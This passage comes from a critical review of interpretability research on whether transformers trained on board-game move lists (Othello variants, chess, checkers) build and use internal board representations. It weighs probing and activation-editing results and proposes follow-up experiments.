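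Their probes, however, read the last layer, which is followed only by the output matrix, so no later layer can use the board. In Karvonen's eight-layer network, editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board, while editing only the eighth made 42.5% legal, hardly more than with no edit. Othello-GPT also responded best to edits around the fifth of its eight layers. The two chess studies are therefore compatible if the networks use the board in their middle layers and it merely remains readable in the last.

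Balogh and Jelasity also found that when the same opponent got the network trained on Lichess games to play an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. The network usually represented a board on which the move was illegal, but played it anyway. Either it made a mistake in going from the board to a move, or something other than the board influenced its choice. Correcting or altering the board at a middle layer in those positions would help to distinguish these explanations.

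### Weaker evidence from checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks of one to eight layers on 22,607 human games of checkers, again one character at a time. Their linear probes classified each of the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the best probe accuracy in any layer and the percentage of sampled games that were legal throughout.

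| Layers | Probe, trained | Probe, untrained | Legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 93 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 100 |
| 8 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 100 |

The board can be read more accurately from deeper networks, but even the deepest yields only 45% fewer errors than an untrained network. The two-layer network plays legally in most games, although the board is barely easier to read from it than from random features.

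Memorisation may account for some of the legal play. The batch size and number of training steps imply about 2,700 passes over the human games, and Joshi and colleagues do not report a check for copied games like the one Karvonen ran.

Joshi and colleagues also trained an eight-layer checkers network on 16 million random games. Probes read the board from its activations with 87.2% accuracy, about the same as for the network trained on human games, but it produced only around a hundred legal moves in testing, compared with 4,808 for the other network. A network with that much information about the board should produce more, so there may have been a problem in training or sampling. The researchers describe their probe results as a weak signal, and they did not edit the activations to see whether the networks' moves changed. The checkers results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the Othello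 findings about whether networks use their board information to choose moves.

### Othello in seven architectures

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven other networks on Othello, from GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters such as Mistral and Llama 2. All seven made almost no illegal moves after training on the full random collection, so legal play doesn't depend on the details of Othello-GPT.

Pretraining on ordinary text gave the models no general advantage. When trained on 200,000 random games, all seven pretrained models made more errors than the same architectures trained from random weights. Flan-T5's error rate was 45.0% with pretraining and 21.2% without it. The models also did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. For models without pretraining that were trained on the full collection of random games, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 5.5%. This jump is surprising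 because the second move is just another next-move prediction, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for a shared board comes from a method for matching words across languages. They ran two networks on the same games, took the vectors from the final layer, and looked for a matrix $W$ that maps one set onto the other:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

In the supervised version, they told the method which vectors came from the same position. In the unsupervised version, they trained $W$ until a second network could no longer tell mapped vectors from genuine ones, then refined the match. Across seven pairs of networks trained on random games, the average cosine similarity after mapping was 0.74 to 0.93 with supervision and 0.73 to 0.97 without. (The abstract describes the unsupervised result as accuracy of "up to 99%", but the highest similarity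 in the results is 97.2%.)

These numbers are weak evidence about whether the networks learned the board. They measure how similar the networks are to each other, and two networks could be similar because they encode legal moves the same way or make the same mistakes. All the networks compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves. In its final layer, Othello-GPT also mostly encodes its choice of move. And without a baseline from untrained or mismatched networks, nobody can tell how much of the similarity the mapping itself creates.

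### Othello with different rules

Chawla and colleagues include such baselines in their study of networks that learn two games at once. They use four games and the same design as Othello-GPT.

| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Effect of a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | four discs in the centre | must outflank a disc | flips all outflanked discs |
| NoMidFlip | as in Classic | as in Classic | flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line |
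| DelFlank | discs spread out | next to one of the player's own discs | removes outflanked discs |
| Iago | as in Classic | as in Classic | as in Classic, with the names of the squares scrambled |

NoMidFlip differs from Classic only when a move outflanks three or more discs in a line, because the middle discs then keep their colour. DelFlank is much further from Othello, since squares can become empty again.

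Each mixed network trained on 20 million random games of each of two kinds. To compare games with different numbers of legal moves, Chawla and colleagues score a forecast $Q$ against the best possible forecast $P$ and a uniform guess $U$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}.$$

The score is based on the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far a forecast is from the best one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. Every network scored at least 0.98 on every game it had trained on, and learning a second game lowered scores by only about half a percentage point.

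The networks' encodings of the two boards overlap. The probe directions for Classic and NoMidFlip are nearly the same in most layers. Those for Classic and DelFlank have a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, but adding a Classic probe's vector changes the predicted moves in DelFlank almost as reliably as adding the DelFlank probe's vector.

The wrong vector may have worked because the edits were strong enough. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the right direction still moves the activations two-thirds as far along that direction, and Chawla and colleagues added their vectors at all eight layers, with a strength they had not fully tuned. Repeating the edits at lower strengths would show whether the two probes are interchangeable.

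### One list of moves, two boards

Many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The best forecast for the next move $x$ after a list $s$ then depends on both games:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}.$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$, and the numerator is 1 if $x$ is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose both games are equally likely, Classic allows ten moves, NoMidFlip allows eight, and seven are legal in both. Each shared move should get a probability of $0.5/10 + 0.5/8 = 0.1125$. A move legal only in Classic should get 0.05, and a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get 0.0625.

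The mixed network represents most of the board the same way for both games and separates the games where their rules conflict. In the last layer, how often the rules disagree about a square explains 95% of the variation in how far apart the two games' directions for that square are. The directions for "empty" are almost identical across the games, because neither game ever empties a square.

From the fifth layer on, a probe can also read how likely each game is, with about 90% accuracy. In the first four layers, it does no better than a probe given only the list of moves, with a separate input for each combination of square and move number. The board probes for Othello-GPT still lack a comparison with such a moves-only probe.

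Chawla and colleagues traced the signal to a short path through the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 5. The layer-4 MLP responds to squares where the two games' boards differ and barely to others. To test the path, they steered it in games that could still have been either kind, and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Classic moves' share was 48% without steering, 68% after steering towards Classic, and 1% after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering another head in layer 5 had no effect.

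A network trained on both Classic and DelFlank mostly represents only one of the two boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic at move 10, so representing both boards would rarely improve the network's predictions during training. On move lists that are legal in both games, probes in layer 5 recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Steering towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. Steering in layer 5 barely changed the predicted moves, so the selection of one game seems to happen in an early layer.

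### Scrambled names and separate languages

Iago uses the same tokens as the original game, but they stand for different squares. If a network's encoding of the board depended on the tokens themselves, the two games might produce unrelated encodings.

At first sight they do. The raw cosine similarity between matching directions is about 0.03, which is what unrelated vectors would give. Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation $R$ that best fits one set of directions to the other:

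$$\min_R \lVert W_{\text{Classic}} R - W_{\text{Iago}} \rVert, \qquad R^{\top}R = I.$$

A rotation can't change the angles between directions, so a close fit means both sets have the same internal geometry. After one rotation per layer, the similarity was 0.98. Random vectors reached 0.68 after their own best rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can partly align even unrelated sets of 192 vectors.

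A further experiment doesn't depend on fitting the probes. Chawla and colleagues found a single rotation for the activations of all layers and ran the network on new Classic games. When they applied the rotation after any of the first seven layers, the remaining layers predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than a uniform guess.

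Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. This describes the geometry fairly, but renaming the squares leaves the learning problem unchanged, so one would expect training to produce a similar geometry for both sets of names. The low raw similarity also means that the network represents the two boards in different directions rather than translating both games into one. Comparing two networks trained separately on Classic would show whether learning the games together makes the geometries match more closely. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and don't report this comparison.

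In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) gave each "language" its own tokens for the same Othello moves. They trained a two-layer probe on games in one language and tested it on games in another. The table shows how the probe's accuracy depends on how many moves have the same token in both languages. A "split" language uses one to three tokens per move, and a "compositional" one names the row and column separately.

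| Second language | No shared tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time over a full game, so 0.53 is only a little better. The probe therefore transfers very little without shared tokens, just as the raw directions for Classic and Iago don't match. Hua and colleagues did not try a rotation, so the boards in their languages may also have had the same geometry. Classic and NoMidFlip share the same token for each square, and their directions do match. Shared tokens seem to bring the two encodings closer when they have the same meaning in both games, but not when their meanings differ, as in Iago.

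The alignment affects the predictions. In an aligned network, editing the board with the other language's probe left an average of 0.20 errors, compared with 0.19 for the language's own probe. In a network without alignment, the language's own probe left 0.28 errors, but the other language's probe left 2.75, slightly more than the 2.68 left with no edit.

Even so, finding the same encoding in two settings doesn't guarantee that what a network learns in one will carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, then trained them further on ordinary games in one language. Legal play improved in that language but not in the other, although the networks' encodings of the board in the two languages were aligned. It improved in both only if the network had learned to predict moves in a common output vocabulary.

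### From board games to ordinary text

Chess gives the strongest reason to think that Othello-GPT isn't a special case. A network trained on human chess games in ordinary notation learns an accurate internal representation of the board, and editing that representation changes its moves. This isn't enough evidence for a general claim about language models.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that the same structure appears in large models, citing Llama 2's linear encodings of places and dates. But a city's location is fixed, whereas a disc's colour can change with each move, so a model could store a map of the world without tracking events in a story. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which extends this research to poker, acknowledges that the clearest evidence comes from structured settings with a well-defined hidden state.

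Tracking also helps less consistently in predicting ordinary text. Nearly every move in Othello depends on the board, while a model can predict many words in a story from grammar and common phrases. The DelFlank result suggests this could matter, since the network stopped maintaining a board it almost never needed. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, whereas real text describes many situations in very unequal proportions.

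Further training can improve how well a model tracks state. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments keep a consistent state over long interactions, although their reliability depends on how well the training covers the behaviour they meet later. This is evidence that models can learn to track state, but it doesn't show how much they have already learned from ordinary text. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out a weakness in tests on standard chess, which is that public text is full of openings and annotated games. Researchers therefore increasingly use unfamiliar positions or altered rules.

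A better test would combine several of these methods. Researchers could explain a rule like NoMidFlip's to a large language model and give it new games in two forms, as lists of moves and as short stories that mention the same squares. They would train a linear probe on the lists, apply it to the stories, and compare its accuracy with a baseline that uses only the words. Then they would edit the model's representation of the board in the middle layers and check whether its answers changed as the new rule requires, especially on squares where ordinary Othello gives a different result. If the probe worked only on lists, the model would represent the board for game notation but perhaps not for prose. If the probe worked on both but the edits failed, the probe might be reading a board that the model doesn't use for its answers.

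A less demanding experiment would extend MetaOthello by reducing NoMidFlip's share of the training games from a half to a tenth, a hundredth and less. This would show how rare a set of rules can become before a network stops separately representing the board those rules produce.
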